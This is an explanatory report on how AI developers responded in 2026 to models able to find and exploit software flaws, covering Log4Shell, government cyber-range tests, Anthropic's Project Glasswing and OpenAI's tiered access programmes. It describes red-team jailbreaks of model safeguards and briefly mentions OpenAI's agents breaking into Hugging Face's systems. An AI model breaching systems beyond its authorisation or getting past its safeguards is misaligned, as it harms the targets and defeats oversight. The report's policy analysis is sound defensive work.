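# Gated access, joint red teaming and coordinated disclosure as responses to AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities

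## Software flaws, AI models that find them, and the three responses

In 2026 several AI models became able to find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little or no human help. Their developers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, responded in three ways. They restricted their strongest models, or those models' strongest cyber functions, to users they had approved (gated access). They worked with other companies and government testers to find weak points in the models' protections by attacking them before criminals did (joint red teaming). They also built channels for reporting large numbers of flaws privately to the people who can repair them, then disclosing the flaws publicly once a repair exists (coordinated disclosure). The effect each response can have depends on what happens to a flaw between its discovery and the day it stops being dangerous.

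### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. One of the most serious in recent years was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log their own activity. As in many open-source projects, its maintainers, the people responsible for the software, are volunteers. They work under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a panel that the US government set up to study serious incidents.

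In July 2013, a member of the open-source community requested a feature that would let Log4j look up data on other servers, and submitted the code for it. The Log4j team reviewed and accepted the code, which had no guard against lookups controlled by an attacker. Programs log all kinds of text from strangers, so an attacker could send a line that pointed to their own server, and a program that logged the line using Log4j would fetch code from that server and run it. The flaw, now known as Log4Shell, was in the code for more than eight years before Apache heard of it. A flaw that the maintainers don't know about is called a zero-day, and they can't patch it until they learn of it.

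On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the problem, a pointer to the faulty code, screenshots and a proof of concept. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a flaw to cause an effect, and a proof of concept is an exploit meant to convince the maintainer. The engineer was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Maintainers first triage such a report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix.

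The fix came quickly. Apache was reviewing code for it by 29 November and had a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, on 6 December. Maintainers often do this work under an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. Apache judged an embargo impractical for a component in such wide use, and its programmers discussed the repair where anyone could read it. On 9 December a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posted a redacted picture of a working exploit on WeChat. Its post analysed the release candidate, and the Board thought it a reasonable hypothesis, though one it could not verify, that the firm or someone close to it had worked out the flaw from the unfinished repair. Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December and published the flaw's CVE number on the same day. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed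 vulnerability one identifier.)

From then on Log4Shell was an N-day, a publicly known flaw that many systems have not yet patched. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted exploits a second. Researchers began examining Log4j closely and found more flaws. Apache released three further upgrades before the end of December, so people who had spent the first weekend patching had to patch again.

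Installing the patch was the slowest step by far. Log4j sits inside other programs and nobody has a list of its users, so many organisations had to find out whether they ran it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

### Systemic fragility

Log4Shell exposed what is called systemic fragility, in which many systems depend on a few shared components, few people maintain those components, and the systems' owners install patches slowly. According to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, the Log4j flaws affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8 percent of those in the main public repository.

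Nearly everyone involved in reporting and fixing the Log4j flaw behaved well. The finder reported it privately, the maintainers had an established process, and a patch existed 16 days after the first email. Organisations still struggled for months. A better-run disclosure would have made a small difference, perhaps denying attackers a day or two, but it would not have helped a hospital find which of its machines contained Log4j.

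The same inquiry also gives a reason not to equate fragile software with actual harm. By mid-2022 the Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it acknowledged that no authoritative data existed. The reason is uncertain. One possible explanation is that breaking in was easy, but an intruder then had to spend hours or days moving through an unfamiliar network, and few people can do that. If so, the shortage of skilled intruders protected many badly patched systems, and an AI model that could do their work would remove that protection.

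AI puts pressure on defenders too. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other open-source projects that much of the internet runs on, divides defenders' work into scanning for flaws, triage, developing and releasing fixes, and upgrading the systems in use. So far, AI has sped up scanning most. It has also made convincing reports of nonexistent flaws trivial for non-experts to produce, and each can take a maintainer hours or days to rule out. As a result, many projects are stuck at triage. Kubernetes, which has more people and better procedures than most, has begun to get stuck at developing fixes, and the foundation expects upgrades to become the next bottleneck.

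### Why the skill is dual-use

Cyber capability is dual-use because attackers and defenders need the same skill. For example, CNCF asks anyone who reports a flaw to first write and test a full exploit, or proof of concept, and warns that maintainers will give low priority to reports without one. Maintainers use the exploit to tell code that is vulnerable now from code that might be vulnerable in theory. The request is reasonable, but the same exploit can be used to attack. The earliest known exploitation of Log4Shell began on 1 December 2021, before the public knew of the flaw, and the company that observed it thought the activity looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own proof of concept. A patch reveals nearly as much as a proof of concept, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong.

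AI models are dual-use in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 previously unknown severe flaws in open-source code, and a person checked each one. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, in one case, a tool for processing GIF images, the model also wrote a proof of concept to show that the flaw was real. Developers cannot simply train this ability away, because defenders sometimes need an exploit for a report. If a model refuses to write one, CNCF advises people to write it themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described using such models for defense. In a two-week exercise, its staff used them to search a staging copy of its own research platform for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several.

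After a flaw is found, defenders need a maintainer to write a patch and every owner of an affected system to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one owner who has not installed it. The attacker must also get into that owner's network and avoid detection.

### What the models can do

AISI is the main independent source on how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole intrusion. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with four subnets and, according to AISI, about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

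Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, luck may account for part of Mythos Preview's rise from three to six. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had not released a new product in the meantime.

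Both ranges were easy to attack because they had no defenders and little defensive software. The testers also told the models to attack, gave them access to the network, and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

By December, AISI had tested models on a harder range with stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its builders (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and the testers did not tell them how. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol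 failed every time. A typical successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and nearly 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that still favoured the attacker: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, automated protection ran but no security team was watching, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and an error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal services more easily than they should have. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that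 the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. That will be very hard, given that the Board allowed a decade for Log4j.

OpenAI's own ratings moved over the same months. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, it may not deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. "Critical" adds a duty to do so during development, even if the company never plans a release. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

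- it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world and without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for stronger safeguards in training: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) officially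 rated the model Critical. Astra scored 100% on a test of building exploits from known flaws. On a fresher set of 20 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the set. With experts directing the assessment, it also built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

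Outside evidence on the rating is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a security company's test, found that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model's score for evading detection was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers took the Zero Energy result as support for a Critical rating of both Astra models. Part of this disagreement may be about what "hardened" means. AI companies use "hardened" or "well-protected" in their thresholds, but Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, acknowledges that they have little agreement on what good protection is. For example, a network with strong settings but nobody monitoring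 it can count as hardened under some definitions but not others.

GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model also rated Critical, helped the company's researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express's November article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The figures are OpenAI's own. Even if the true numbers are much lower, one group of maintainers would receive hundreds of emails like the one that reported the Log4j flaw.

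### How each response is meant to help

Gated access acts on the discovery of flaws. The developer releases a model, or its cyber functions, only to approved users, in the hope that they will find and patch flaws before anyone hostile has an equally capable tool. The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview first to large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported its Blue and Red tiers in August. Gated access helps with systemic fragility only by giving defenders time. It doesn't speed up triage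 or installation, though some approved users own enormous numbers of machines and can patch those themselves. It also does nothing about open-weight models, whose developers cannot control their use because anyone can download the parameters.

Joint red teaming acts at the same early stage and is meant to stop attackers from using a widely available model to find a flaw or turn it into an exploit. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to test it. Much of it targets safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that monitor requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that outside testers at AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber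 request OpenAI had given them. The model was already on general sale, and OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. Testing together also lets companies and governments compare results, as the British and American institutes did in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Joint red teaming doesn't repair software, but it helps by keeping the number of capable attackers down while maintainers fix the flaws.

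Scaled disclosure targets triage, reporting and patching, which are limited by the small number of maintainers. It aims to minimize their work by merging duplicates, having a person check every report, and including a tested exploit and a proposed patch. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with patches attached. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security, including $1.5 million to the Apache foundation, which received the email reporting Log4Shell. Scaled disclosure is the only one of the three responses that adds to maintainers' capacity, but it can also overwhelm them if reports arrive faster than they can read them. Like the other two, it leaves system owners to install the patches, which is where most of the delay in fixing Log4Shell occurred.

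### Events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 and reports over 500 previously unknown severe flaws | Axios |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| April | Mythos Preview is the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack | AISI |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes both of AISI's ranges | AISI |
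| 23 July | British and American government testers publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 | NIST |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, its first model at that level | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals | Anthropic |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers | The Indian Express |
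| 1 December | AISI reports that two Astra models solved its hardest range | AISI |

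## The case for giving selected defenders the model first

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The argument for giving them a head start has three premises. Other developers will soon build equally capable models. A few organisations maintain software on which most others depend. If those organisations search first, they can close the worst flaws before attackers start looking.

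### The argument

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page attributes its strength in cybersecurity to its ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, every company trying to build a better coding model is also building a better tool for finding software flaws, and Anthropic could delay the spread of the capability but not prevent it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, put open-weight models about eight months behind the best closed ones, going by past trends. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year.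 If China already has them, gated access gives defenders no head start against Chinese state hackers, and the argument for it has to rest on the head start against criminals and less advanced states.

So many systems share the same software that 50 organisations could plausibly help protect everyone else. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disrupted airports around the world, and a fix from the same company would reach just as many systems. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain the estimate. Picking the right organisations is difficult. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in networking edge devices, which connect a private network to the internet. The Chinese hacking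 group Volt Typhoon got into many critical networks through such devices from Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco. Of the three companies, only Cisco was among the partners that Anthropic named at launch.

Anthropic published three examples with its April announcement as evidence that searching first can work. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool used inside many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

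For this to work at scale, defenders have to find the same flaws that attackers would have found. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but more likely the weaker model missed most of the flaws. If so, an attacker with a weaker model would have missed most of them too, which supports giving defenders the stronger model first. But an attacker with an even stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders would have to repeat the search with each new generation of models.

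Defenders also have to finish the repairs before their head start ends. Ee and Kraprayoon compare gated access to a pandemic lockdown, which allows time for vaccines but does not cure anyone. China's "zero Covid" policy kept infections low for two years but ended in a wave of deaths, because the country's vaccines were less potent and too few old people had taken them. Gated access would likewise only postpone attacks if it ended before the software was fixed.

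The R Street Institute, another US think tank, agrees that attackers with powerful models could pose profound risks. But it argues that the basic task is still to find and patch bugs, and that there are better strategies than tiering access to the leading tools. A supporter of gated access can agree about the task and still think it matters who starts first. The case for gating also doesn't require access to stay restricted permanently. Anthropic's stated goal is general release once it has safeguards that reliably block misuse, though in May it acknowledged that no company, itself included, had them.

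### From GPT-2 to differential access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had thought the precaution excessive, and some called it a publicity stunt.

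A defender with early access to a model can fix the software flaw that an attacker would have used. GPT-2's staged release also gave society time to prepare, but people could do little with that time because no comparable fix could stop readers from believing fake news.

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface to its own servers. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane described this approach as structured access, in which the developer keeps the model, lets people use it, and can monitor, restrict or end that use. Gated access to cyber models depends on this control. If Anthropic had given its partners the model's parameters, a single leak would have permanently ended the defenders' head start.

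*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to cybersecurity eleven months before Glasswing. It proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Its publisher, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists three approaches for different levels of risk: developers should promote lower-risk capabilities to defenders, control the distribution of medium-risk ones and give certain defenders priority, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default.

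The 2025 report described an arrangement very like Glasswing. In its "rapid response force of keystone defenders", AI developers would form small coalitions with organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation to speed up testing and patching. All three became Glasswing partners. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the report, so Anthropic may have reached the same idea independently.

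### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. They include the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA, and the networking and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

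Partners use the model to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on. Anthropic also expected them to test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At those prices, $100 million would cover four trillion tokens of reading if the model wrote nothing. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, including $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Credits can fund finding flaws and writing patches, but they can't pay a volunteer to review the patches. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source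 developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), and that was also in credits.

Partners have only a loose duty to share information and best practices with each other, "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on lessons learned and whatever fixes it could disclose, and it published an update on 22 May, about halfway through that period. Around the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, it began allowing partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers. This change was important because a bank that finds a flaw in a shared component can't get it fixed without telling the maintainer.

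On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the announcement does not list them. Such requirements are essential to the case for early access, since an intruder in a partner's network might be able to use the model too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new members brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name them. SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, lists Okta, Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA among the new members.

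The US government's role grew over the year. In April, Anthropic mentioned only discussions with officials about what the model could do. In June, it said it had worked closely with the government and others for several weeks before the expansion. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions, and moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted tier. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic reviews each applicant for that tier with the US government, but existing members needed no new approval for models they already used.

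The government could also cut off access. Anthropic reported an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The R Street Institute describes what appears to be the same order as a federal decision barring foreign nationals from using the models, and says it led Anthropic to pause their rollout. By late August Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5, but after this episode a foreign member cannot count on having the model when it needs it.

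### What the partners report finding

Anthropic reported that by 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team judged the false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

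The count of high or critical flaws roughly tripled between May and October, to about 33,000, including those Anthropic found itself. Partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. Unlike the May figure, the 129,000 includes flaws of every severity.

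| Published | Count | Where the flaws were | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Over 10,000, high or critical | Partners' software | Partners, with some help from third parties |
| May | 1,587 real flaws among 1,752 examined | Open-source projects | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
| October | At least 129,000, any severity | Partners' systems | Press reports name no verifier |
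| October | 5,500, any severity | Open-source projects | Press reports name no verifier |

The best-documented checks covered a sample of 1,752 open-source findings, all of which Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4% of cases. The partners' count of serious flaws could be too high by a similar proportion if they relied on the model's ratings without correcting them. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the partners' methods to show whether they did.

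Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the October figures came from a survey of members, and that only 33 organisations supplied data. That would be an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. For that to be true, the rest of the around 200 members would need to have found nearly as many flaws each as those who answered. The estimate seems high, because most members had joined only in June and the heaviest users were probably the most likely to reply.

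Punto Informatico also gives a figure of over 9,300 patches. However, Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so dividing 9,300 by 129,000 would not give a meaningful repair rate. Outsiders can't fill the gap from Anthropic's public ledger, because it covers only open-source software. As Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, it leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. These fixes may be both the programme's largest benefit and the hardest to check.

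### The developer's commercial interest

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post, made public by accident in March, described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The news unsettled the cybersecurity industry before anyone outside the company could test the claim. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* notes that the company is in effect selling protection against the threat it is publicising. Gating makes such claims harder to trust, since people without access can't check how good the model is. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support gated access, list this among its drawbacks.

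The best reply is that some outsiders were able to check. AISI, which has no product to sell, found that the model outperformed all earlier ones on its simulated networks. The security company XBOW called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of web exploits. Mozilla's 271 fixes are in a browser that anyone can examine. Anthropic also cites two academic benchmarks on which the model came first, but these are weaker evidence because Anthropic supported their development.

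Defenders of the programme can add that Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping its best model off the general market. This reply is less convincing, because the credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their listed price and introduced 50 large organisations to a product they would later have to pay for.

If rivals were about to build similar models, giving maintainers a head start was useful even if Anthropic profited from it. A commercial motive is more reason to doubt the claims that only Anthropic and its partners can check, such as the survey total, than to doubt that the model is unusually capable.

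### Why large companies first?

Apple, Google and Microsoft already employ some of the best security teams in the world. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast them with "trailing-edge organizations" such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems on old software and can't match the salaries that banks pay security staff. These organisations have survived partly because human attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. AI attackers that are cheap to run could quickly remove that protection, and it would be perverse to give early access to the companies best able to protect themselves.

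Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, makes the case for starting with shared code. He runs the Linux Foundation, so he speaks as a partner in the programme. He argues that hospitals, banks and telephone companies all depend on open-source software whose maintainers have never been able to afford the best security tools, and that Glasswing gives those maintainers access for free. On this view a hospital benefits without using the model, because others have fixed the software it runs. Large companies matter for the same reason, since a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows is also fixed for every hospital that installs the update.

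Even direct access might not help a hospital much. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a regulated hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and introduce it without disrupting care, and can't get such people quickly. They would rather governments funded tools for particular settings, and cite a US programme that is spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including simulated hospital networks to test it on. They also suggest sending engineers to work alongside staff at organisations that can't hire their own. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, likewise regard Glasswing as important but limited in scope and want the federal government to take the lead.

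The objection shows that fixing shared software leaves a lot undone, but not that Anthropic chose the wrong organisations to start with. A hospital still has to install the update, and a better version of Windows doesn't fix a weak password or a badly configured server. The indirect benefit also depends on maintainers finishing their repairs. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, by early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 open-source flaws as fixed. The June expansion did extend access to healthcare and water organisations, and since October regional hospitals and municipal utilities have been able to apply for the broadest tier.

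Access differs between countries as well as companies. The first partners were mostly big US firms, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) objects that, apart from Britain and the EU, most of the world had no access to the strongest cyber models. A government without access still benefits when Mozilla fixes Firefox, but it can't use the model to search its own tax system or power grid software for vulnerabilities, and no Glasswing partner has a reason to do that for it.

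## The case for verifying users and opening access widely

In April 2026, a town's water company that was not on Anthropic's list of partners could not use Mythos Preview to search its own network for flaws, however much it needed to. A developer can instead publish conditions for access and admit everyone who meets them. OpenAI argued for this approach on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

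### OpenAI's argument

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme to give verified users more help with security work. The company wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

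The same request to find flaws in a program can be routine work for a maintainer or preparation for a crime by a thief. OpenAI concluded that the risk depends partly on the model and partly on who the user is, what the company knows about them and how much access they have. If so, a developer can offer a strong model to everyone with its safeguards on, and relax some of them for people who prove who they are. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. It expected to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software.

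Wide access also helps defenders fix problems that a few large partners can't solve, such as weak passwords and badly configured servers in a single hospital's network.

OpenAI and the supporters of Glasswing agree that attackers will soon have comparable models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted in February that many such models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. They disagree about whom to help in the meantime. Admitting more users means more people looking for flaws, but it also raises the chance of admitting an attacker. If one approved applicant in a thousand were dishonest, a programme with 50 members would probably contain none, and a programme with 5,000 would contain about five. The harm those five could do depends on which functions they get, and both companies eventually divided their programmes into tiers.

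### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. Anyone could use the model for ordinary programming, but classifiers checked for suspicious requests. Users faced fewer blocks if they verified their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme.

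In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and able to examine compiled programs for flaws without their source code. OpenAI offered it only to users in the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It reasoned that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its general models, but that a model trained to be permissive needed tighter control. OpenAI was therefore choosing which defenders could use its most permissive model, although the same announcement argued against making such choices. Even US government agencies could not use it at first, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, although OpenAI gave it to the American and British government testers to evaluate.

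By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differed between levels. The user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and a document explaining it. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 either triggers a block or declines to write the exploit and instead offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model builds a vulnerable test server, writes the exploit and documents how to use it and how to prevent the attack.

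The user then asks to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the verified user, and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds a tool to attack live targets and tries it on the local test server. This early version differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it would carry out, so access required stronger verification of the user. OpenAI had not intended it to be much more capable.

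In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue gives most defenders general models with fewer safeguards, and Red gives approved users specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

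Blue made so little difference because it removed only the classifiers that block some requests from outside the model. The model itself is also trained to refuse some requests, and Blue left those refusals in place. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that gets around password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A red team might use this program to show a company how an intruder could take over its employees' accounts, and a thief might use it to take them over. Of the four versions that OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request.

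OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra because the model was rated Critical. It planned to release the model generally but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and extend it to Blue users later. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The staggered release frustrated users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

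Three months later, Blue users still had little to gain from Astra. Under OpenAI's access rules as they stood on 30 November, each tier changed the safeguards as follows:

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
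| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That supports its claim to have opened access widely, but only for models that were no longer its strongest. For its strongest models, it was choosing a small number of organisations, much as Anthropic had done in April.

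### Anthropic's three tiers

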